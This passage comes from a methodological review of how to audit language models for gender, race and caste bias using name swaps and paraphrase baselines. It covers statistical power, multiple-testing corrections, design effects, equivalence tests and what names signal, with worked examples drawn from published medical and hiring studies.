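The simplest re-analysis used 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after the researchers had removed those where gender was medically relevant. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when the patient's gender changed and 14.1% when a sentence was paraphrased, a difference of about seven questions that is well within chance (p = .27). For a 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = .04), and the JSD was also larger for the gender change. Most of the larger model's changes therefore look like general instability, but gender may explain some of them. The evidence for a gender effect is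 modest because the researchers tested two models with two measures without correcting for multiple comparisons.

A second re-analysis challenged the conclusion of *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a model make four edits to each of 100 patient summaries and health questions: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound unsure, or adding exclamations and other "colorful" language. Four models and 36 medical students then answered yes or no to three questions, on home care, a clinic visit, and tests or referrals. The researchers concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than the students, but they had no paraphrase for comparison.

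Yang and colleagues compared their edits with a baseline of neutral paraphrases, using two Llama 3.1 models. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Five were significant after correction, all for colorful language with the smaller model. None of the tests of swapping or removing gender was significant. The five significant results amount to two findings, on home care and on visits, each measured in more than one way. Matching was also least reliable for the colorful edits, which were so heavy that many paraphrases changed fewer tokens than they should have. This made it easier for the edits to show a larger effect than the baseline. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases were within the tolerance for the number of tokens changed.

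The comparison with medical students has a separate weakness. It uses mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the edited ones. Mutual information is limited by how much the answers vary. A model that recommends tests for 99% of patients can score at most 0.08 bits, even if no edit changes its answers. A group of students who say "yes" half the time and change one answer in five, equally often in each direction, would score 0.28 bits and appear more stable. The models almost always recommended tests and almost never recommended home care, so their low scores may partly reflect how little their answers varied.

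The third re-analysis used DiscrimEval, a benchmark that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. Each of its 70 scenarios calls for a yes-or-no recommendation and explicitly states the person's age, race and gender. Yang and colleagues took a 60-year-old white man as the baseline and tested 14 changes to that profile. With Llama 3.1 70B, making the person Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. But none of the 14 changes shifted the answers significantly more than a matched paraphrase did.

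A test using biographies found a clear effect of gender. Researchers asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, using biographies with the gender swapped or the text paraphrased. Swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 with the smaller model and 0.49 with the larger one, and neither figure is plausibly due to chance. The models' answers hardly changed, though. With the larger model, gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the two answers were typically 15 or 20 log-odds units apart and a shift of half a unit rarely mattered. The same shift could matter much more for applicants close to a passing mark.

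### Checking the method

A test that rejects most effects might be too strict, so the researchers ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the two Llama models, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases with the smaller model and 96% with the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. With the smaller model, this had no significant effect on four of the five measures and a barely significant effect on the fifth (p = .046).

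These checks show that the method works at the extremes, but they provide little evidence that it works for effects as small as those in hiring, where a name might change two or three decisions in a hundred.

A baseline that takes less work is to run the same prompt several times and see how much the answers vary. Yang and colleagues tried this as well, with ten runs of each prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model in MedPerturb, 14 changed the answers by more than repeated runs did, including gender swaps on two questions with the larger model. Twelve of those 14 did not change the answers by more than the paraphrase did. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not account for the whole difference, but repetition measures only the randomness in a model's output. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would show no variation,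 even if it changed its answer whenever "somewhat" was replaced with "fairly".

### What a result below the baseline means

Any paraphrase might change the meaning. If GPT-5.2 turned "nobody lost a refund" into "refunds went smoothly", the applicant's achievement would sound vaguer, and a good interviewer might fairly take off a mark. Such changes raise the baseline above what sensitivity to wording alone would produce, so a real identity effect has to be larger for the test to detect it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a null result means only that they couldn't distinguish the effect from the baseline. With 100 patients or 70 scenarios, the test could miss effects worth knowing about.

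A better baseline for a name test is another name from the same group. Replacing "Priya Raman" with another Indian woman's name changes about as many tokens as replacing it with "Oliver Bennett", and it leaves the description of her work unchanged. This assumes that the two Indian women's names suggest much the same person in other respects.

A small excess over the baseline is also no reason to trust the model, because neutral rewording may itself change the output often. If a diagnosis depends on whether someone wrote "somewhat" or "fairly", that is a serious problem for the patient, whether or not the model shows gender bias.

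### Instability and direction

The strongest reply to Yang and colleagues is that instability should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. It can change many individual answers, but its effects should mostly cancel out in an average over many texts and names.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used 9,346 pairs of emergency cases built from a Boston hospital's records. The two patients in a pair differed only in gender and an invented first name, and five models rated how urgently each needed care. In a "blind" condition, the researchers removed the name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral, which should make the two texts in a pair identical. Any difference between their ratings is therefore probably noise between runs. The ratios in the table divide the number of pairs in which the female version got the less urgent rating by the number in which the male version did.

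| Model | Ratings changed, gender and name swapped | Ratings changed, blind | Ratio, swapped | Ratio, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates under 5% to chance, and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. But three of the five changed their ratings about as often, or more often, in the blind condition, where the two texts should have been the same. The researchers measured the noise between runs directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%. The blind condition is an imperfect substitute for that measurement in the other models, because removing the patient's age may make a model less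 sure of its rating.

DeepSeek showed a gender effect in the direction of its flips. With the identity cues, the female version got the less urgent rating in roughly 770 pairs and the male version in roughly 360. For chest pain, the split was 91 to 10. Without the cues, it was even. The flip rate was almost the same with and without the cues, so comparing only the rates would miss the effect. Replacing a name with another of the same race and gender also changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's ratings, with a ratio of 1.02.

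DeepSeek's results also show that the measured effect of "gender" depends on which details a compound edit changes. The ratio was 1.57 when the stated gender and pronouns changed but the original name stayed, and 2.15 when the name changed too.

An unsigned comparison, which ignores the direction of each change, can miss a consistent effect. Suppose that any edit shifts a model's log-odds at random, with a standard deviation of 1, and that swapping a text to female also lowers them by 0.3 every time. For small shifts, the JSD is roughly proportional to the square of the change in log-odds. The average squared change is 1.00 after a paraphrase and 1.00 + 0.3² = 1.09 after a swap. With 400 texts, the difference of 0.09 has a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of about 0.10, so it would be hard to distinguish from chance. The signed difference is −0.30 with a standard error of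 about 0.07, so it would be easy to detect.

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the JSD detected effects far better than the flip rate did. However, the simulated identity edit shifted the result for each text up or down at random, so the simulations show that the JSD is good at detecting extra scatter, but not how well it detects a consistent shift in one direction.

This matters most for DiscrimEval. The tests behind its 0 out of 14 were all unsigned, although the average shift of +1.00 for Black people was signed. The researchers say their regression suits this benchmark less well because each profile is compared with a single reference instead of being swapped in both directions. They could still have subtracted the paraphrase's log-odds from the edited profile's in each of the 70 scenarios and tested whether the average difference was zero. The result shows that editing the profile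 didn't change the answers more than rewording did, but the changes could still have tended in one direction.

Signed averages are rarely exactly zero in a finite sample. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which swapped details such as gender in the profiles of simulated survey respondents, estimated that with 100 profiles, noise alone produces an average shift of about 0.09 standard deviations in one direction or the other. A signed average can also miss a real effect that raises some people's scores and lowers others', which is a good reason to report both kinds of measure.

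Rewording can push answers in a consistent direction. Yang and colleagues found this when they repeated an experiment on pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. After the same correction was applied to both sets of tests, the probability of refusing treatment differed significantly in five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups, and paraphrasing a group's cases shifted it significantly in 18 of 28 tests. Averaging over many texts wouldn't remove such a shift, but comparing two versions that have had the same kind of edit would, provided the shift is the same in both. For example, if inserting any new name lowers an applicant's score by 0.1 points, the 0.1 disappears when the researcher subtracts the scores under men's names from those under women's.

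### Templates that state a person's race

Two edits that look equivalent can differ in how natural they sound. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) filled templates such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" with different racial groups. They then asked models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. Across several sets of templates, many models wrongly classified sentences about White people as negative more often than sentences about other groups, and were less likely to classify them as positive.

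The researchers doubt that prejudice against White people explains the results. They suggest that American writers usually mention race only when a person isn't White, so "a White cartoonist" is a more unusual phrase than "a Black cartoonist", and that this affects the models' answers. Linguists call the unstated default "unmarked". The explanation is plausible, and the researchers found similar irregularities for gender and sexuality, but they have not proved it. They say a proof would probably require training a model from scratch on text that mentions everyone's race equally often. The models they tested are also small and old, and the distortion was generally smaller in the newer ones.

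A paraphrase of matching length would not correct for this, because it controls for how much of the text changes but not for how strange the result sounds. Averaging over more templates wouldn't help either, since the oddness always counts against the same group. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing the sentence without any mention of race, though a model may not treat "a cartoonist" as equivalent to "a White cartoonist".

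DiscrimEval may have the same problem. Llama 3.1 70B favoured all four minority groups over the white reference profile, by 0.69 to 1.00 in log-odds. A preference for minorities could explain this, but so could the word "white" lowering the reference score. This is less of a problem for tests that use names, because every applicant has one.

### Which earlier findings the criticism reaches

Flip rates are the measure most vulnerable to a missing baseline. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 15% of Gao and colleagues' pairs, but it is unknown how many of those answers would also have changed if one White name had been swapped for another.

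The average gaps are much harder to attribute to random variation. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of Gao and colleagues' pairs. If its answers had varied at random, it would have favoured the White name in about 698 of these, give or take 20 or so, but it did so in 953. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, which they aren't quite, because the same names recur, but random variation is still a poor explanation for such an uneven split.

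The Texas results are safer still, because Gaebler and colleagues compared versions edited in the same way and used many names and several wordings of the instructions. Facchini's results on founders' origins rest on only a few names. Testing more names would address this weakness, but adding more pitches would not, because a quirk of one name would recur in every pitch.

In Singapore, Tan and colleagues could have added a neutral section of the same length to the plain résumés, perhaps on notice period and driving licence, to measure the effect of having any extra section. This control is less important for measuring the gap between the best and worst groups, because every group had an extra section.

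The dialect penalty Törnberg found is so large that instability could hardly explain it. But a neutral paraphrase would change neither dialect nor informality, so it couldn't show which of them caused the penalty.

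## Sample size, random variation and statistical power

Averaging over many texts can separate a consistent effect from instability, but only if the study has enough texts and names. Rao and colleagues found no significant effect of caste on GPT-4o's scores for 50 transcripts. GPT-4o may have scored the castes alike, or the test may have been too small to show a difference. Simple arithmetic can roughly estimate how large an effect the test could have missed.

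### Four sources of variation

Scores in a name test vary for at least four reasons. The model may score the same text differently from one run to the next. Some transcripts are better than others. Two names from the same group may have different effects. And a differently worded prompt may raise or lower all the scores, or change how much the name affects them.

Scoring two versions of the same transcript and subtracting one score from the other removes differences in quality between transcripts. Suppose one interview would get 4.2 under a man's name and another 2.8, and a woman's name adds 0.1 to each. The interviews are 1.4 points apart, but the difference between versions is 0.1 for both. Subtraction also removes the general severity of a prompt. It does not remove variation in the effect itself, for example if the name adds 0.2 to one interview and nothing to the other.

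Vohra and Ravikiran show what can happen when this matching fails. They reran part of their hiring test with reworded instructions. Under one of the new wordings, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. The gap arose because a flaw in the schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which had already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference almost disappeared.

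### Why 2.8 standard errors

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would detect with a stated probability, called the study's power and usually set at 80%. At the usual 5% level, a result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would miss significance half the time by chance. For the estimate to be significant 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

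For a comparison between two sets of *n* scores, where σ is the standard deviation of the random noise in a single score,

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × σ × √(2/*n*)

An estimate can be significant and still be smaller than the minimum detectable effect. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student essays written with the help of language models, had about 20 essays per gender in each condition. In its control condition, it could reliably detect only gender differences of 0.909 standard deviations or more, yet it found a significant difference of 0.661 (p = .045). In a study of this size, any estimate above about 0.64 is significant, so if the true effect is modest, a significant estimate is likely to exaggerate it. Among students who used a neutral model, the difference was 0.220 and not significant, but the minimum detectable effect was 0.875, so this result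 is weak evidence about whether the model introduced bias.

Researchers can also check the calculation by adding a known bias to their data. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their medical triage rankings, where the minimum detectable effect was 0.232 positions. They recovered added biases of 0.25 and 0.50 positions clearly, but couldn't distinguish those of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

### What the Texas and Indian name tests could detect

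Before running the Texas experiment, Gaebler and colleagues measured how much a model's marks varied when it scored the same applicant repeatedly. They reported a "variance" of around 0.5 points on the scale from 1 to 5. Variance is measured in squared points, so they probably meant a standard deviation. The main figures below assume they did, and the last column treats 0.5 as a variance instead.

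| Comparison | Number of scores | Detectable effect, standard deviation 0.5 | Detectable effect, variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, women against men | 3,204 and 3,204 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| Texas, one race against another | 1,602 and 1,602 | 0.049 | 0.070 |
| Indian transcripts, any one cue | 200 and 200 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

These figures are optimistic because they include only the model's own randomness, and not differences in how a cue affects each transcript or differences between names from the same group. For the Indian test, the noise estimate also comes from other models and a different prompt. GPT-4o's actual noise may have been lower, since Rao and colleagues averaged several ratings to get most of their scores.

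The Texas effects would have been hard to detect in the Indian test. An applicant's average mark equals 1 plus the share of runs with a mark of at least 2, the share with at least 3, the share with at least 4 and the share with 5, so differences in pass rates at these four thresholds add up to the difference in average marks. If women's names raised the pass rate by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points at thresholds of 3, 4 and 5, the average mark would rise by 0.06 points. With a standard error of 0.05, the Indian test would have detected a rise of that size about 22% of the time.

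The null results for caste and region rule out large effects. All their p-values were above .10, so each estimate was less than 1.645 standard errors, or 0.08 points, from zero. The 95% confidence intervals extend another 1.96 standard errors, so they reach at most 0.18 points from zero, or 0.25 if the noise had a variance of 0.5. The tests would almost certainly have detected a surname effect as large as the 0.444-point UK advantage in hireability, but they could easily have missed one of 0.05 points.

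Rao and colleagues calculated in advance how many participants to recruit, but this calculation did not cover the name test. They aimed for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.40, which they called medium. By Cohen's conventions, an f of 0.40 is a large effect, 0.25 a medium one and 0.10 a small one.

### Twelve tests at once

Rao and colleagues ran twelve tests, one for each combination of three cues and four traits. If the names had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The traits overlap, so the tests weren't independent and the true chance was probably somewhat lower.

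The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here .05/12 = .0042. The two gender results, at .031 and .034, are well above this threshold. Holm's method starts with the same threshold and relaxes it after each significant result, so it would stop at the first test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results rather than the chance of any false finding, but the gender results aren't significant under it either. Even if the researchers had chosen hireability in advance as their only outcome, three tests would have required a p-value below .017.

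Correcting for multiple tests makes small effects harder to detect. With twelve tests, the 2.8 in the formula becomes about 3.7, and the minimum detectable effect in the Indian test rises from 0.14 to 0.19 points. But an audit with many tests needs it. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) ran 330 tests, one for each combination of 11 models, ten domains and three types of bias. At an uncorrected 5% level, about 16 could have been significant by chance, so the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method. One alternative is to name a single primary test before collecting data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and treat everything else as secondary.

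### More calls do not add more names

A researcher can easily ask a model about the same name a thousand times, but this gives a precise result only for that name and little information about others from the same group. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that models recommend, makes the general point that repeated queries are not independent observations, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of queries.

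The *design effect* shows how much this matters. If each name has *m* scores, and *r* is the correlation between scores that share a name, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent scores by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Even a small correlation between scores for the same item matters when *m*, the number of scores per item, is large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's judgements, had 8,387 scores for 63 items, or about 133 each, with a correlation of 0.066 within items. The design effect was 1 + 132 × 0.066 = 9.7, so the scores were equivalent to about 870 independent ones.

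In a name test, each transcript appears with both men's and women's names, so its quality cancels out when the two groups are compared. But each name belongs to only one group, so its peculiarities still affect the comparison.

Facchini's experiment on startup founders used 36 names, with 150 calls per name in each run. If the calls are treated as independent, each run had more than a 99% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.20 standard deviations. But the results varied more between names than that assumption allows. Among names of the same origin and gender, the average amounts offered by GPT-4.1 in 2025 had a standard deviation of 4,643 euros, whereas random variation between calls alone would have produced 2,677. The ratio of the variances is about 3, so the 5,400 calls gave roughly as much information as 1,800 independent ones. A correlation of only about 0.013 between calls using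 the same name is enough to produce this ratio. In 2026 the ratio was about 2.

Facchini therefore also calculated the detectable effects for each name. The table gives the smallest change, in standard deviations, between GPT-4.1's 2025 and 2026 results that the study could detect with 80% power.

| Effect | Counted by call | Counted by name | By name, corrected for nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
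| Elite university | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gender | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Country of university | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Origin | 0.16–0.17 | 0.26–0.35 | 0.34–0.47 |

The comparisons by origin have the least statistical power because each origin had only six names, while each gender had eighteen. Whether the analysis counts calls or names can also change the conclusion. The drop in the advantage of French names has a corrected p-value below .001 when counted by call and .131 when counted by name. Auditors usually need the analysis by name because it tests whether the drop holds for French names in general, while the analysis by call tests only the six names used.

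Facchini would have gained more from adding names than from adding calls. Even an unlimited number of calls would have reduced the standard error by only 18%, because it would have removed the noise between calls but left a standard deviation of about 3,800 euros between names. Spreading the same 5,400 calls over 72 names would have reduced the standard error just as much.

Extra calls about the same transcript have limited value for the same reason. *AgentFairBench* (2026) simulated tests that score matched sets of applications several times and average the results. With two calls per version, twelve sets had a 33% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Adding a third call raised the chance to 48%, while doubling the number of sets to 24 instead raised it to 66%. The paper treats two calls as the minimum because noise can't be measured from a single call.

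The American standards agency NIST recommends a similar distinction for benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to compare language models. NIST's *New Report* separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The full report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends mixed models, a statistical method that estimates how much of the variation lies between questions and how much between repeated answers to the same question. This method can also treat names and transcripts as samples, and Gaebler and colleagues used it for their check on individual names.

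### Yes-or-no decisions

When a model answers only "yes" or "no", McNemar's test serves the same purpose as subtracting scores. It excludes every pair in which both versions got the same decision and tests whether the remaining pairs split between "yes"-to-"no" and "no"-to-"yes" changes more unevenly than expected by chance.

Suppose that a model judges 100 applications, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and its decision differs in 15. If 12 of these flips favour the man and 3 the woman, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is .035. If the split is 11 to 4, the flip rate is still 15%, but the probability is .12. A change in one application determines whether the result is significant at the .05 level, so neither result should carry much weight alone.

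The standard error of the gap is roughly √(flip rate ÷ number of pairs). With a 15% flip rate and 100 pairs, it is √(0.15/100), or 3.9 percentage points, so the smallest gap this test could reliably detect is about 11 points (2.8 standard errors). Hiring effects have typically been 2 or 3 points. Detecting a 2-point gap at the same flip rate takes (2.8/0.02)² × 0.15 = 2,940 pairs. If the researcher gave each application only one name and the model accepted half of them, the test would need 9,800 applications per group to detect that gap.

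Ignoring the pairing during analysis can also hide effects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used McNemar's test on 766 to 2,500 pairs and reported 52 biases, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Only 35 had confidence intervals that excluded zero. The paper calculated these with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two independent groups, so the intervals were probably wider than the paired data justified.

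### Setting the temperature to zero

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the model's randomness but often doesn't eliminate it, as in the Japanese résumé study. Two of the services that Vohra and Ravikiran used add randomness that a customer can't switch off.

If a model gave the same answers on every run, repeating the test would add no information. Most of the random variation would remain, however, because the results would still depend on which names and transcripts the researcher had picked.

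Temperature 0 can also hide a small effect in any one text. Suppose a name lowers the probability of a mark of 4 from 70% to 60% and raises the probability of a 3 from 30% to 40%. At temperature 0, the model gives a 4 both times. The effect shows only in texts where the name changes which mark is most likely, and a small study may include few of those. If an employer runs its scoring system at a higher temperature, the test should use that temperature too.

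### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. A researcher who wants to show that needs an *equivalence test*, a test of whether the effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Usually, the researcher calculates the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, and checks that all of it lies within the margin.

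Suppose an employer sets a margin of 0.1 points. In the Indian test, which had a standard error of 0.05, the interval would extend 0.082 either side of the estimate, so the test would pass only if the estimate were within 0.018 of zero. Even if names had no effect, that would happen only 28% of the time. The Texas gender comparison had a standard error of about 0.0125, so any estimate within 0.079 of zero would pass.

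The two kinds of test can give results that look contradictory. Vohra and Ravikiran estimated that Black names raised hiring scores by 0.047 points, with a standard error of 0.023. The 95% interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, just excludes zero, so the effect is significant before correction for multiple tests. The upper end of the 90% interval, 0.084, is below their margin of 0.090, so the effect is also significantly smaller than the margin. Together, these results suggest that there may well be an advantage, but a small one.

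Their first attempt to do the same for rankings was inconclusive. With 150 sets of four applicants, the data could not rule out an effect of up to 0.174 positions, which exceeded the margin of 0.067. They then added 600 sets, which brought the bound down to 0.052, within the margin. Because they decided to add these sets after seeing the first result, the p-value of .013 is somewhat less trustworthy than if the sample size had been fixed from the start.

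Both margins matched effect sizes that Lukk had published. That makes sense for a replication of Lukk's results, but smaller effects may still be harmful. An employer should choose a margin based on its consequences for applicants, and preferably set it for the pass rate. A difference of 0.1 in average marks can change the pass rate by 10 percentage points if the whole shift happens at the passing mark.

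Proving equivalence often takes more data than people expect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and found that none stated a margin in advance. In one of Singh's own comparisons, two models disagreed on 17.66% of questions, and Singh calculates that showing their accuracy to be within 2 percentage points of each other would take 2,730 questions for 80% power. That is too few, because the formula sets the margin at 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors, but an equivalence test can fail on either side. With 2,730 questions, the test would succeed only about 60% of the time even if the models were equally accurate. The correct multiplier is 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93, which gives about 3,780 questions. The same correction applies to tests meant to show that names make no meaningful difference to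 decisions.

### Interactions between identities

A researcher may want to test whether a Black woman's name has an effect beyond the separate effects of race and gender. This interaction is estimated by measuring the gender effect among Black names and among White names, then subtracting one from the other. Each effect is estimated from only part of the data, and the difference between them includes the errors of both. With four equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the overall gender effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as much data.

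In the Texas design, each combination of race and gender had 801 scores. The minimum detectable difference in the gender effect between two races is 2.8 × 0.5 × √(4/801), or about 0.10 points, compared with 0.035 for the overall gender effect. In the Indian test, which had 100 scores for each combination of gender and caste, the minimum detectable difference in the gender effect between two castes is 0.28 points. A study can therefore be large enough to detect a gender effect but too small to show much about whether that effect differs between races.

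The same problem affected Vohra and Ravikiran's primary test of whether the effect of Black names differed between ratings and rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported.

An interaction can also come from the scale of measurement. Facchini tested 32 interactions between elite education and the founder's gender or origin. Two remained significant after correction, both for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where an elite university raised offers to women by about 51,000 euros less than offers to men. But the model already funded women so often that their funding rate had less room to rise. Suppose an elite degree multiplies everyone's odds of funding by four. A man's chance might rise from 50% to 80%, and a woman's from 75% to 92%. The gains are 30 and 17 percentage points, although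 the degree has the same effect on the odds. When Facchini analysed the odds instead of the amounts, the interaction disappeared.

### Refusals and missing scores

All these calculations assume that the model answers. If it fails to answer for one group more often than for others, as Mixtral 8x7B did for Asian applicants in Texas, the remaining answers are no longer matched across groups.

Suppose a model returns a score for 77% of the White versions of some applications and 71% of the Asian versions, and the additional unscored Asian versions would have scored a point below average. Leaving them out would raise the Asian average by about 0.08 points, more than the smallest racial effect that the Texas study could detect. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

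Some failures are avoidable. Facchini used a fixed rule to recover all 251 answers that broke the required format. In the experiment with six pitches, Claude Fable 5.1 had failed on 0.73% of requests with minority names and 0.27% of those with majority names, so discarding the failures would have introduced a very small bias.

For genuine refusals, a researcher can limit the comparison to transcripts that received a score in both versions. This restores the matching, but the result then applies only to those transcripts. The results should also include the refusal rate for each group, because an applicant whom the system refuses to score may be worse off than one who receives a low mark.

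### Calculating a sample size

The following calculation covers a comparison between men's and women's names in interview scores. It needs a pilot study and a pocket calculator.

1. Choose the smallest effect worth detecting, δ. Take 0.05 points.
2. Score some transcripts repeatedly under one name to find the noise, σ. Take 0.5, as in Texas.
3. Score the pilot transcripts under several names from each group. Use a mixed model to estimate how much the gender effect varies between transcripts, τ, and how much individual names vary within a group, ω. Both are standard deviations. Take 0.2 and 0.05, which are invented but plausible.
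4. Decide how many names from each group to try on each transcript, *k*, with one call per name. Take 4.
5. With *n* transcripts and *N* names per group, used equally often, the standard error is

√[ (τ² + 2σ²/*k*)/*n* + 2ω²/*N* ]

6. Find values of *n* and *N* that make 2.8 times this number no larger than δ.

With the values above, the first bracket is 0.04 + 0.125 = 0.165, and 2ω² is 0.005. The sum under the square root must be at most (0.05/2.8)², or 0.000319.

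| Names per group | Transcripts needed | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | no number is enough | – |
| 20 | 2,396 | 19,168 |
| 40 | 852 | 6,816 |
| 80 | 644 | 5,152 |
| 160 | 574 | 4,592 |

Going from 20 names per group to 40 cuts the number of transcripts needed by almost two-thirds, and names are easy to add. Beyond about 80 names per group, the number of transcripts becomes the main constraint. An employer that only needs to detect an effect of 0.1 points would need 161 transcripts with 20 names per group. An employer that planned twelve tests with the Bonferroni correction would use a multiplier of 3.7 instead of 2.8. With 80 names per group, it would then need roughly 1,400 transcripts instead of 644 to detect an effect of 0.05 points.

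The formula can also give the smallest effect a design could detect. With the same assumed values, the Texas design of 801 transcripts and 80 names per gender could detect a gender effect of 0.046 points, and the Indian design of 50 transcripts and about 30 names per gender could detect one of 0.16 points.

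## What a replaced name conveys to a model

Using 80 names per group instead of 20 averages out the quirks of individual names, but not anything the names in a group have in common. If most of the Black names also suggest a poor family, adding more names will only give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of race and class. Increasing the sample size therefore can't establish that two versions of a transcript differ only in perceived race, gender or caste.

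### Race, class and whatever else comes with a name

Early researchers thought class was a minor problem. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names on their résumés. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Fryer and Levitt (2004) also used demographic data to argue that names probably signal race and not class. Its own five surveys, with 11,530 participants in all, indicated that names signal both.

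What a name signals about race is hard to separate from what it signals about class. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people are less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers tend to choose it. Jalen and Nia are examples, while DaShawn and Tanisha are more common among the children of less educated mothers. A researcher who picks the clearest racial signals will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a lower class. Picking names like Nia reduces that problem, but then a null result may only mean that the reader didn't perceive the name as Black.

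*AgentFairBench* reports how ten volunteers recruited by its authors rated its 30 names. The volunteers always identified the intended race. They also read 56% of the Black names as lower in status, against none of the White ones, and 95% of the Hispanic names as belonging to someone born abroad. Four language models recovered race just as reliably but disagreed about class. One read 93% of the Black names as lower in status, while another read none that way. Two models given the same names may therefore respond to different implied traits, which complicates any comparison between them.

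In the fill-in-the-blank test by Bhetwal and colleagues, all five models also leaned towards more popular names and names associated with older people, though a name's length made no difference. A list that pairs common White names with rare Black ones would therefore confuse the effect of popularity with that of race. Names can also suggest religion and nationality, as *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) points out, and an Indian surname may indicate religion and region as well as caste.

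### What each way of choosing names builds in

Public records show which names people in each group have, but researchers must still choose which to use. Rozado chose from the most common names in each group, which are typical but signal race only weakly. Gaebler and colleagues used a statistical model based on embeddings to select the most distinctive names in a voter file. Those names signal race clearly, but they are unusual, and the embeddings reflect how people write about names as well as who has them. Because embeddings are related to language models, it is also less surprising that language models recognised the intended groups.

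Facchini's names came from GPT-4o itself. This is convenient for groups such as Kurdish and Roma founders, for whom an American voter file is of little use. But a model asked for typical names may supply stereotypes, and other models trained on similar text may share them. People from the group should check such a list before anyone uses it.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared three lists of names from published research in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. From each list, they took the 50 first names most strongly associated with each combination of race (Black or White) and gender. Three models gave medical, salary and legal advice to users with these names, and the researchers measured how much each answer differed from the same model's answer to a user with no name.

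These shifts correlated at about 0.99 between lists, even though the lists had few names in common. But the shifts for Black and White names also correlated at about 0.99, so most of the shift must come from adding any name at all. The agreement between lists is therefore weak evidence that they would give the same racial gap. The lists differed widely on another measure. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify users as Black, White or unknown, it identified 8.6% of the users with Black names as Black with one list and 35.6% with another.

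### When the model misses the cue

Those rates are far below the 90% or more that most models achieved in the Texas manipulation check. One explanation is that a first name alone is a weaker cue than a full name with a title; another is that a model allowed to answer "unknown" doesn't have to guess. The second explanation doesn't fit Llama 3.1 8B, which recognised at most 11.2% of the Black names and classified nearly everyone without a cue as White. A manipulation check should therefore present the name exactly as the scoring prompt does.

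Whether the model recognises the race a name is meant to convey seems to matter. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the race the model inferred was associated with a difference of $1,239, while the race the cue was meant to convey was associated with a difference of only $238, which was not significant. If a model recognises the race conveyed by a third of the names on a list, the average over all the names will understate how differently it treats people whose race it recognises.

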